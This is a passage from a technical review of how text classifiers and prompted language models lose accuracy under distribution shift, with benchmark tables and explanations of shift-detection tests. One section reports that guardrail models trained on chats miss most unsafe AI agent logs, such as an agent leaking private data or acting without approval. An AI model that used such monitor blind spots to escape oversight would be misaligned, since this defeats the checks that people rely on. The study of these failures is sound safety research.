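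The benchmark is less likely to explain why the probes trained on single questions failed. If counting words is enough to find most of the underspecified turns, the data contained a usable signal that these probes did not detect.

#### Forecasting hostility on three platforms

Conversations with the same number of turns can also differ in kind. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) trained models to predict whether a civil discussion would turn hostile, using discussions between Wikipedia editors, debates on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and technical discussions on the programming site GitHub. The median discussion in all three training sets has five messages, so length is not the main difference.

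The table gives results for a large version of RoBERTa. Each cell shows macro-F1 and then the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision:

| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on Reddit | Tested on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.42 |
| Reddit | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.43 |
| GitHub | 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.35 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
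| Random scores | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.23 |

These are averages over training sets of different sizes, from 300 discussions to all that were available, so a model trained on the full set may do better. The largest training set had 538 discussions for GitHub, 2,508 for Wikipedia and 11,802 for Reddit. The extra data gives the Reddit models an advantage, and may be why they rank the Wikipedia discussions slightly better than models trained on Wikipedia do.

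The second number in each cell depends on the base rate, so it can only be compared within a column. About half of the Wikipedia and Reddit discussions turn hostile, but fewer than a quarter of those on GitHub do.

Transfer from GitHub to Reddit gives the worst result. The GitHub models have a macro-F1 of 0.35 on Reddit, and giving every discussion the same label would yield 0.33, so the models must put nearly all of the discussions on one side of the threshold. Their ranking is still slightly better than chance (0.56 against 0.50). As in Verma's fake news audit, the threshold tuned on the source data failed by more than the ranking did, but here the ranking also lost most of its accuracy.

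The meaning of the label changes with the platform. Paid online workers marked personal attacks in the Wikipedia discussions. For Reddit, a discussion counts as hostile if a moderator removed a comment for rudeness. The GitHub cases come mainly from discussions that moderators had locked. A language model identified the toxic comments, and people checked them. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from different standards of hostility.

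Yuan and colleagues reduced the drop in performance by training the model to also predict what the writer of each message was doing, such as complaining, agreeing or criticising. Linguists call these actions speech acts, and they depend less on a platform's vocabulary than individual words do. For models trained on Wikipedia, this second task raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.64 to 0.67 on Wikipedia, from 0.61 to 0.63 on Reddit and from 0.42 to 0.54 on GitHub. A model with the same structure but without the second task scored only 0.41 on GitHub, so the structure does not explain the gain.

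GitHub also has the most distinctive vocabulary of the three, which fits the idea that differences in vocabulary made transfer harder. But the second task did not improve transfer from GitHub to Reddit, where macro-F1 stayed at about 0.34.

### From chats to agent logs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools. Its log, often called a trajectory, contains the user's request, the agent's messages, its commands to the tools and the tools' output. Harm can occur in any of these parts. For example, an agent might receive a harmless request and then send private data to the wrong address.

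Most guardrail models take much simpler input, such as one prompt or one prompt with one reply, so somebody has to convert a log into that form before the model can label it. For guardrails that take a request and a reply, for example, *RePolicy* (2026) joins all of the user's messages into a single request and puts everything the agent and the tools produced into the reply. If one part is missing, it inserts a fixed sentence. The resulting "reply" may contain dozens of commands and program outputs, unlike any reply in the model's training data.

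*AgentDoG* (2026) found that guardrail models trained on prompts and short dialogues often had extremely low recall on agent logs. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged fewer than 10% of the unsafe logs. *AgentDoG* attributes this partly to the lack of agent logs in the models' training data.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested one small guardrail model, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, on both kinds of input. Its F1 was 0.75 on ToxicChat and 0.10 on ATBench, a benchmark of long agent logs. A version nearly seven times larger scored 0.08 on ATBench. A guardrail model trained on agent logs scored 0.71, which shows that the benchmark is not impossibly hard. The small model's expected calibration error, which measures the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was also much higher on ATBench (0.49) than on ToxicChat (0.06).

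#### Separating the format from the policy

The drop from 0.75 to 0.10 looks like an effect of the format, but agent logs also come with a new policy, meaning different rules for what counts as "unsafe". A change of policy can alter F1 substantially even when the format stays the same. *CHILLGuard* (2026) ran the same Qwen3Guard-0.6B model twice on the same Chinese test data, changing only how it counted the model's middle category, for controversial content. F1 was 0.47 with the loose setting, which counts that category as safe, and 0.74 with the strict setting, which counts it as unsafe.

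Two of the benchmarks that Pham and colleagues used supply a written policy with each case. In DynaBench, the policy comes with an ordinary interaction, so mainly the policy is new to a chat guardrail. In PolicyGuardBench, the policy comes with an agent log, so both are new. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | ATBench (agent logs) | PolicyGuardBench (agent logs and policies) | DynaBench (policies) |
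|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, plain fine-tuning on several formats | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Qwen3Guard-0.6B scored moderately under new policies and very low on both kinds of agent log, which suggests that the format lowered its scores more than the policies did. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks also differ in their base rates and subjects.

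PolicyGuard-4B's developers trained it to check agent logs against a written policy, and it is by far the best model in the table at that task. But it scored 0.07 on ATBench, which also consists of agent logs. ATBench has no written policy and records the agent's steps in a different layout, and either difference could have caused the failure. A guardrail model that works on one kind of agent log may therefore not work on another.

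A model given a new policy may not apply it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested this with images and found that models could often recognise risky content but did not consistently change their decisions when a different policy applied to the same image.

A team can measure the effect of format alone by rewriting chats it has already labelled. For example, it could present the same request and reply as an agent log, with the usual headings and some harmless tool output, and then run the classifier on the new version. The correct label stays the same under the team's codebook, so any loss of accuracy comes from the new format.

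#### Training on several formats

Pham and colleagues used a similar idea for training. They had a language model turn 1,000 cases from existing safety datasets into longer conversations, logs of single agents, and logs of several agents working together. With the original prompts and replies included, they had about 8,500 training texts. The original prompts averaged 53 tokens, and the single-agent logs averaged 1,000.

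They then trained Qwen3Guard-0.6B on these texts to produce UniGuard-0.6B. Besides the usual training on labels, they added a contrastive term, which pulls together the model's internal representations of versions of the same case that share a label and pushes other cases apart. Another term penalises the model when its confidence doesn't match how well it does on other versions of the same case.

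On ATBench, plain fine-tuning on the new texts raised F1 from 0.10 to 0.47, and the full method raised it to 0.66. Nearly all of the additional gain came from the contrastive term, since F1 was also 0.66 without the confidence term. The confidence term improved calibration, reducing the expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.08.

The representations changed as intended. For each text in a development set, the researchers looked up the text with the most similar representation. The closest match was another version of the same case 3% of the time in the original model and 43% of the time in UniGuard.

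After the new training, the model performed about as well on its original task. Its F1 on ToxicChat stayed at 0.75, and its scores on seven other tests with prompts or replies changed by about one point at most.

Without precision and recall, UniGuard's F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.65 on agent logs can't show how well it separates safe logs from unsafe ones. Flagging every log would give a similar F1, 0.67 if half of them are unsafe and 0.62 if 45% are. The original model missed most of the unsafe logs and UniGuard doesn't, but that is a weaker result than the rise in F1 suggests.

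The generated agent logs also differ from the original cases in content as well as format, so the gain isn't due to the format alone. Each log illustrates one of 14 types of failure, including wrong tool settings, acting without approval and wasting resources. There would be no reason for a chat guardrail model to label wasted computing time unsafe, so the new data taught the model a broader definition of "unsafe" along with the new format.

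Two further experiments help to tell these apart. Leaving the single-agent logs out of the training data lowered F1 on ATBench only from 0.66 to 0.62, probably because the multi-agent logs remained. Leaving out the user prompts made almost no difference. Pham and colleagues also added training examples with written policies, which the original data lacked. This raised F1 on PolicyGuardBench from 0.65 to 0.70 but barely changed it on ATBench, so training on policies helped where the model had to apply one and did little for agent logs in general.

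## Whether prompted language models have the same problem

Suppose the team drops its classifier, writes its definition of toxicity into a prompt and has a large language model label the news comments. The model never trained on the team's social media posts, so differences between those posts and the comments don't affect it. But the text it did train on and the prompt the team chooses can still be a poor match for the comments.

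### What takes the place of the source data

Developers of the leading models rarely disclose their training text. It probably includes many news comments, but the team can't check whether those comments resemble its own. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly unfamiliar data is hard to define for such models, so it starts with a small model trained only on synthetic stories without spelling mistakes. Any typo is certain to be new to that model.

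The training text may also include public test sets, a problem called contamination. If a model was trained on a benchmark's texts together with their gold labels, that benchmark is source data. A high score on it is then little evidence that the model can accurately label news comments that weren't in its training text.

The prompt serves as the codebook, but the team chooses its wording by checking it against some labelled posts. If the model wrongly flags jokes about referees, the team may add a sentence exempting them without knowing how it will affect the labelling of comments about politicians.

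### Why prompting could help

The football shortcut came from a surplus of abusive football posts in the team's sample. A prompted model was not trained on that sample, so it did not learn from it to treat the word "football" as a sign of abuse. Its own training also covered many kinds of text. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that language models have some resilience to mild covariate shifts, though larger changes of language or subject still reduce their accuracy.

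Results on emotion labelling support this argument. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compared classifiers fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test texts with zero-shot systems, which get instructions but no labelled examples. Under nearly every way of averaging the datasets, the three leading zero-shot systems scored between 0 and 2.6 points below the fine-tuned classifiers. In the hate speech tests that Yin and Zubiaga looked at, fine-tuned BERT models lost 2 to 30 points of macro-F1 on new datasets. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that a well-prompted model often outperforms a classifier trained on data from a different source than the texts it labels.

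A classifier trained on many sources compares better with a prompted model. *From Specialization to Generalization* trained a language model on a collection of hate speech datasets, leaving out a different one each time and testing on it. The trained model generally did better than the same kind of model given only a prompt, so some of what it learned from the other datasets' labels must have carried over.

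### Whether the model follows the definition

A team can change the definition in a prompt by rewriting a few sentences, which would make concept shift much easier to handle if the model followed the new definition. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warned that a model may instead label by the general concept it learned in pretraining. Such a model would leave harmless swearing unflagged even if the prompt included the newspaper's rule that it counts as toxic.

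An ordinary test can't detect this when a label's name and definition lead to the same answer. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) separates the two by reassigning the definitions. For example, a team could swap the definitions of "hateful" and "offensive". A model will then swap its labels only if it follows the definitions rather than the names.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, which is an everyday concept. Most of them did worse on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. This is consistent with prompted models relying on the everyday meanings of labels, but the fine-tuned classifiers had also trained on labelled examples of the genre and topic categories, which could also explain the difference.

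The written codebook may also be incomplete. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that some boundaries between labels depend on agreements that the original coders reached in training and discussion but the published codebook leaves out. A prompted model can't learn these agreements from the labels, as a fine-tuned classifier can, so it scores worse on the source dataset, but it also doesn't carry one group's agreements over to the next dataset.

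### GPT-4 on 27 tasks with protected labels

Early studies mostly tested language models on public benchmarks. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, looked for data whose labels GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen. They found 11 datasets used in recent social science articles, either stored in password-protected archives or available only from the researchers. The datasets provided 27 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet criticises a scientific paper or whether a manifesto sentence is about the future.

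For each task, the researchers took the prompt from the original coders' instructions where they could. GPT-4 labelled 250 texts, and the researchers revised the prompt after reading its mistakes. GPT-4 then labelled another 1,000 texts for the final test.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

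On nine of the 27 tasks, precision or recall was below 0.5. GPT-4 usually flagged too much, with recall higher than precision on 20 tasks. Some of the spread in F1 must come from base rates, which ranged from below 5% to 71%. Unfamiliar text can't explain all of the spread, because two tasks on the same collection of US political speeches had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81.

Revising the prompts helped only a little. Pangakis and Wolken measured the gain on the same 250 texts whose errors had guided the revision, so the gain on new texts would probably be even smaller.

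They also fine-tuned BERT on each dataset. With 250 training texts, GPT-4 did better on 18 of the 27 tasks. Only 14 tasks had enough labels to train BERT on 1,000 texts, and BERT did better on ten of those. BERT's training and test texts came from the same dataset, so these results show what a team gains from labelling its own target data, but not how BERT would do after a shift.

The study shows that GPT-4 could do many labeling tasks well without having seen the answers. It doesn't show how much contamination had raised scores elsewhere. Pangakis and Wolken suggest contamination as one reason their scores were lower than earlier ones, but their tasks may have been harder. They cite a 2023 study better suited to measuring the effect of contamination, which compared datasets released before and after the models' training and concluded that contamination was widespread. Also, only the labels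 were protected from contamination, since many of the tweets and speeches were public.

### Tests of current models

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, gave 19 language models 18 public social science tasks with zero-shot prompts. They compared the results with scores that another team had published for GPT-4 and for RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on each task. The table gives macro-F1 for eight of the tasks:

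| Task | Random labels | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | GPT-4 in 2023 | 19 models in 2026, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.66–0.93 |
| Misinformation | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Stance | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.56–0.76 |
| Discourse acts | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.46–0.71 |
| Emotion | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39–0.62 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.18–0.60 |
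| Toxicity prediction | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.42–0.63 |
| Empathy | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.21–0.31 |

The best 2026 model beat GPT-4 on 16 of the 18 tasks. It still scored below fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine of the 17 tasks with a published RoBERTa score, although RoBERTa is several years older and far smaller.

The progress since 2023 is probably smaller than the table suggests. Several of GPT-4's scores are far below those of random labels. Scores that low are more likely to mean that many of its replies were counted as wrong because they weren't in the expected format than that it misunderstood the tasks. The 2026 models may also have seen these benchmarks in training, which Ibrahim and Zaki say they can't rule out.

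Contamination didn't help with grading empathy in online peer support replies, where all 19 models scored below random labels. Since so many different models failed at a task RoBERTa learned from examples, the prompt may not convey how the coders assigned grades. Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each option, was also overconfident. It was at least 90% confident on 78% of the empathy items but right on only 38% of those.

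A score below 1 is hard to judge when people also disagree. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures whether the three labels agree less. A model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

They ran this test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised the number of passes to 95, but that figure is generous because Omar and colleagues chose the method using the same items they used for the test. Eleven of the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

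Results depended heavily on the dataset, with every model passing on the restaurant reviews in CEBaB and none passing on Measuring-Hate-Speech. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90, but replacing one of the three labels with a model's lowered this to 0.61 at best. A task that is easy for trained people can therefore be hard for every model. Some passes mean little, because five datasets had human agreement below 0.2, and in simulations even random labels could pass when agreement was below 0.1.

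Accuracy also varies between tasks on the same material, so a good result on one label doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which labels conversations with coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.57 and 0.84 against 100 gold labels, depending on the task. As with Pangakis and Wolken's political speeches, the source of the texts didn't change.

### Changing the prompt or the model

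A fine-tuned classifier's labeling rule f stays fixed while the data change. A prompted model's error rate can also change when the data stay the same, because any change to the prompt or the model changes f.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) compared GPT-5's labels with a human annotator's on 110 items. They agreed on 84.5% of the items when the prompt asked for conservative labels and on 92.7% when it didn't. The same change in prompt changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the annotator by only two percentage points.

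Examples in the prompt can matter more. *IntLawNER* (2026) tested how well models mark the names of treaties, courts and similar entities in texts on international law. Adding five examples raised F1 by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 14.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which moved from near the bottom of the ranking to second place. The examples probably showed the models where a marked passage should begin and end, the same kind of convention that affected Graehl's scores for personal information. A team that compared models without examples could easily reject one that would do better with them.

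Two capable models can also disagree under the same prompt. *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash label 1,863 sentences from seven domains, including politics, finance and technology. They agreed on 76% of the labels for positive or negative tone and 73% for how certain the speaker sounded. At least one model must be wrong wherever they differ, but the comparison doesn't show which.

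*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that the provider of a commercial model may make such a change without telling anyone, and that older versions may disappear. Pangakis and Wolken repeated 14 of their tasks in November 2023, seven months after the first run, and found that F1 was 0.022 higher on average. That is reassuring about GPT-4 in 2023, but a team can't use it to predict how the next update will affect its own prompt.

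### When wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, such as two newspapers. Suppose 10% of the comments at each newspaper are toxic, and the model finds 80% of them at both. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at the first newspaper and 8% at the second, where readers use more sarcasm. It then flags 12.5% of comments at one and 15.2% at the other. With 5,000 comments from each, the difference is highly significant, and more comments would only make it more so. (The numbers are invented.)

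Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. For example, they compared how often Conservative and Labour manifestos take right-wing economic positions.

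| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that the human labels don't show | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. It was between 31% and 50% for models between the smallest and the best. Even when a model's labels showed a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% to 77% on average.

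Random labels produced far fewer false differences than GPT-4o did. Random errors are equally common in both groups, so they hide differences but rarely create them. A model's errors depend on the text, so they can be more common in one group and create a false difference. Each comparison is a small distribution shift inside a single dataset, because the groups contain different texts. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, which almost guarantees that the groups differ in topic.

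"Wrong" here means different from the conclusion drawn from human labels. When the human result was close to the threshold for significance, the risk of a false difference rose to nearly 70%, and a second group of human coders might well have changed some of those conclusions too. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they accounted for this uncertainty. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best may do better, but gains were already slowing. Increasing Llama models from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk only from 37% to 32%.

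The study is named for how easily a researcher could exploit this. For 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this still happened for 70%.

Better prompts did little to lower the risk. Choosing the model that scored best on a human-labelled sample reduced it by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Human labels helped most. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences fell to about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any method that used model labels. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false differences, at best to the intended 5%, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points.

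The comparison favours small human-labelled samples because Baumann and colleagues cut larger datasets down to about 10,000 texts, and 1,000 human labels can reproduce much of what a sample of that size shows. With two million comments, the team could hope to detect much smaller differences, which 1,000 labels would miss.

### Small classifiers trained on a model's labels

Labelling two million comments with a large model can be expensive, so a team may have it label a few thousand and train a small classifier on the result. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, tried this on 14 tasks with protected labels. These are the median scores on held-out human labels:

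| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The small classifier did almost as well as GPT-4 and, like GPT-4, tended to flag too much. It learned GPT-4's mistakes along with its correct labels, so high agreement between the two would not show that either is right.

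All of these tests used texts from the same dataset as the training texts. The small classifier has learned from a single source, so on new data it has the problem that prompting was supposed to avoid. Even if a language model labels the team's social media posts perfectly, a classifier trained on those labels will learn the football shortcut and apply it to the news comments.

The remedy is to have the language model label comments from the target dataset and train the classifier on those. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) does this for hate speech, with LLaMA as the teacher and BERT as the student. This improved BERT's performance on new datasets without any human labels from them. The study then adds human labels in a second round of training, which can correct some of the teacher's errors. Without human labels, the student can only learn the teacher's criteria for hate speech, even if the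 new dataset's codebook defines it differently.

### Which shifts remain

Prompting does not correct for label shift. Using the median recall, precision and base rate from Pangakis and Wolken's 27 tasks, precision would fall from 65% to 15% if the base rate fell from 24.5% to 3% and the model's error rates stayed the same. With a fine-tuned classifier, the team could raise the score threshold for flagging a case. A prompt that asks only for "toxic" or "not toxic" returns no score, so the team has no threshold to raise. The tendency to flag too much also does more damage to precision when positive cases are rare.

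Prompting helps most with covariate shift, because the model has no small training sample whose quirks it could learn. It doesn't fully prevent errors from the shift, as the misses on very long inputs and agent logs showed. It also doesn't make the error rate equal across groups of texts, which a comparison between them requires.

With concept shift, the team no longer needs thousands of new training labels to change the definition. It still needs some labels made under the new definition, because the output won't show whether the model applied the newspaper's rule about swearing or a different definition of toxicity.

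## What unlabelled data can show: detecting a shift and predicting accuracy

Before paying for labels on a sample of the news comments, the team can check whether they differ from the social media posts and use the classifier's own scores to estimate its accuracy on the comments. Both checks cost little and are sometimes useful. But neither can replace labels, because anything the team computes from unlabelled text would be the same if the correct labels were different.

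### Testing whether two collections differ

A two-sample test measures how unlikely the observed difference between the two collections would be if both came from the same distribution, p_s(x) = p_t(x). This is routine for a single number such as text length, but much harder for data with thousands of features. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several methods for testing such data on images, and three of them carry over easily to text.

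One is to train a domain classifier, a model that tells source texts from target texts:

1. Take 10,000 posts and 10,000 comments, and tag each text with the collection it came from.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to predict the tag.
3. Run it on the other half and count the correct tags.
4. Compare the count with coin flipping. If both collections came from the same distribution, the number of correct tags would follow a binomial distribution with a probability of 0.5.

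With 10,000 held-out texts, any accuracy above about 51% is significant at the 5% level, but with only 100, the domain classifier has to get at least 61 right. To see what is new about the comments, the team can also read the ones that the domain classifier most confidently tags as comments.

A kernel two-sample test needs no training. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two items are. The one Rabanser and colleagues used is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between the two items' lists of numbers and σ sets the scale. It is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones. The test compares similarities within and between the collections, using a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²):

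MMD² = average similarity of two posts + average similarity of two comments − 2 × average similarity of a post and a comment

If these averages are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.14. To check whether chance could produce a value this large, the team shuffles the "post" and "comment" tags among the texts, recalculates MMD², and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 shuffles reach 0.14, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so the test is slow for large collections.

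The easiest way to detect a shift is to test the scores that the annotation model already produces. For every possible score, the team compares the share of posts below it with the share of comments below it. The largest gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. With 1,000 texts on each side, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. A model with ten classes returns ten scores per text, so the team runs ten tests, and each could raise a false alarm. To compensate, the significance threshold for each test must be 0.5% instead of 5%.

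Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing images of one class. The table shows how often each test detected them, by the number of target images:

| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted labels of the image classifier | 22% | 46% | 57% |
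| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kernel test on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Kernel test on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |

These rates are averages over very different shifts, from faint noise to severe distortion, so the ranking of the tests is more informative than the percentages. With 1,000 images, the test on the classifier's scores detected strong distortions 97% of the time, but missing images from one class only 40% of the time. The test that used only the predicted labels, as black-box shift estimation does, was considerably less sensitive. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, probably because it has to learn the difference from scratch using only half of the data.

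### Detectable shifts that do no harm

A significant result means only that the collections differ. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, then tested it on angles between 180 and 355. The shift was easy to detect, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

They also found that the training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, differ significantly, although researchers had treated them as random draws from the same distribution. Many of the images that the domain classifier rated most typical of the test set were sixes, and the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference did not reduce labelling accuracy either.

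The same thing happens with text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, studied twelve pairs of datasets in which source and target have the same task but different kinds of text, such as film reviews and reviews of local businesses. As a reference point, they trained a simple domain classifier on word counts for each pair, and its AUROC was always at least 0.967. The change in the task classifier's accuracy ranged from a gain of 6.9 points to a loss of 22.6. A word-count test would have detected a shift in all twelve pairs, including the three in which accuracy rose.

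A two-sample test is therefore nearly pointless for a team moving from social media posts to news comments, since the two will almost certainly differ. The test is more useful when nothing should have changed. If a newspaper's comments this month suddenly differ from last month's, the cause may be a new topic, a wave of spam or a fault in the collection software, and someone should investigate.

### What a distance between datasets says about errors

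In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that connects the distance between two datasets to the error rate on the target. It applies to tasks with two classes. Let H be the set of all classifiers that the team's training method could produce, and let e_s(h) and e_t(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target. Then, for every h in H,

e_t(h) ≤ e_s(h) + D + λ

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the source and some fraction of the target. D (½d_HΔH in the original notation) is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach.

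To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is also wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most e_s(h) + e_s(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

The team can estimate e_s(h) from its held-out posts, but this number contains no information about the comments.

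The team can estimate D without labels, but D depends on the pair of classifiers in H whose disagreement rate differs most between the two datasets, and the team's own classifier may be nothing like them. Suppose one rule in H flags 98% of comments and 2% of posts, and another flags nothing. Their disagreement rates on comments and posts differ by 96 percentage points, so D is at least 0.96, and the bound allows almost any error rate. Values this high are normal for text. The word-count classifier separated film reviews in the SST-2 dataset from business reviews on Yelp with an AUROC of 0.998, so D would be close to 1, yet the task classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp.

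Nobody can measure λ without target labels. In practice people assume it is small, which can make the upper limit on target error too low. For example, the two newspapers from the discussion of concept shift receive identical comments, so D is 0, but their definitions of "toxic" disagree on 10% of them. Any classifier must be wrong about each of those comments at one newspaper or the other, so λ is at least 0.10. The team's classifier has an error rate of 6.4% at the first newspaper and 14% at the second. If the team treated the first as its source and ignored λ, it would report 6.4% as the upper limit for the second.

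### Flagging unfamiliar texts one by one

The team could test comments individually rather than as whole collections, setting aside those that look unfamiliar and letting the classifier label the rest. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Two scores are common for text. One is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen label. The other is text likelihood, which measures how well a language model trained on source texts predicts the new text.

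Arora and colleagues explain when each should work by dividing a text's features into two kinds. Background features have nothing to do with the label, like the word "movie" in a film review or "book" in a book review. Semantic features do, like the word "best" in either. If the two kinds are independent of each other, then

p(y | x) ∝ p · p(semantic | y) · p(y)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. An ideal classifier would be just as confident about book reviews as about film reviews. A language model responds to both kinds of feature, so it also detects that the text is about books.

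The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa for confidence and GPT-2 for text likelihood. In addition to the twelve pairs with a background shift, they tested two pairs with a semantic shift, in which the target contains only classes that are missing from the source. There, confidence detected the target texts better, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.89 against 0.60 and 0.75 for likelihood. Likelihood did better on eleven of the twelve background pairs. Here are five of them, where SNLI, MNLI and RTE are tests of whether one sentence follows from another:

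| Source and target | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| Yelp to SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| SNLI to RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| RTE to SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
| MNLI to RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

AUROC here is the chance that a random target text looks less familiar than a random source text. By that measure, likelihood is clearly the better detector. But a team that wants to avoid wrong labels should care more about the last column. Across all twelve pairs, the loss in accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with the AUROC of confidence and only 0.29 with the AUROC of likelihood. Twelve overlapping pairs are not many, but the pattern makes sense. When the classifier labels the new texts accurately, its confidence stays high. Confidence then detects the shift poorly, but the team has no reason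 to set those texts aside.

Both models have fewer than 120 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers retested only one background pair with a larger version of RoBERTa, and on that pair confidence no longer did worse than likelihood at detecting the shift.

Neither score worked reliably on challenge datasets, which people build to expose a model's weaknesses. One such dataset, HANS, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words, although the second does not follow from the first. A classifier that has learned to treat shared words as evidence that the second sentence follows is confident about these pairs. Confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HANS, while likelihood reached 0.98.

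On another set, built from sentence pairs in which one word is replaced by its opposite, the AUROC of likelihood was 0.045. The second sentence repeats nearly all of the first, and repetition is very easy for language models to predict, so these texts usually received higher likelihoods than the source texts. A rule that flags only unlikely texts misses them, but a two-sample test on the likelihoods would detect the shift because it responds to differences in either direction.

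The hardest set to detect consisted of film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the correct label. The AUROC was 0.54 for likelihood and 0.64 for confidence. Even a word-count classifier trained on both the original and edited reviews reached only 0.78. Detectors find little difference because an edited review is still an ordinary film review, but a sentiment classifier that relies on anything other than the edited words will still mislabel it.

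### Finding the groups of texts that lose accuracy

A small average loss can hide a large one in a particular group of texts. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a method called SHIFT to find such groups. It builds on a way of splitting the change in error into two parts. Let L_s(x) be the chance that the classifier is wrong about text x if the correct label follows the source, and L_t(x) the same if it follows the target. With E_s and E_t for averages over source and target texts,

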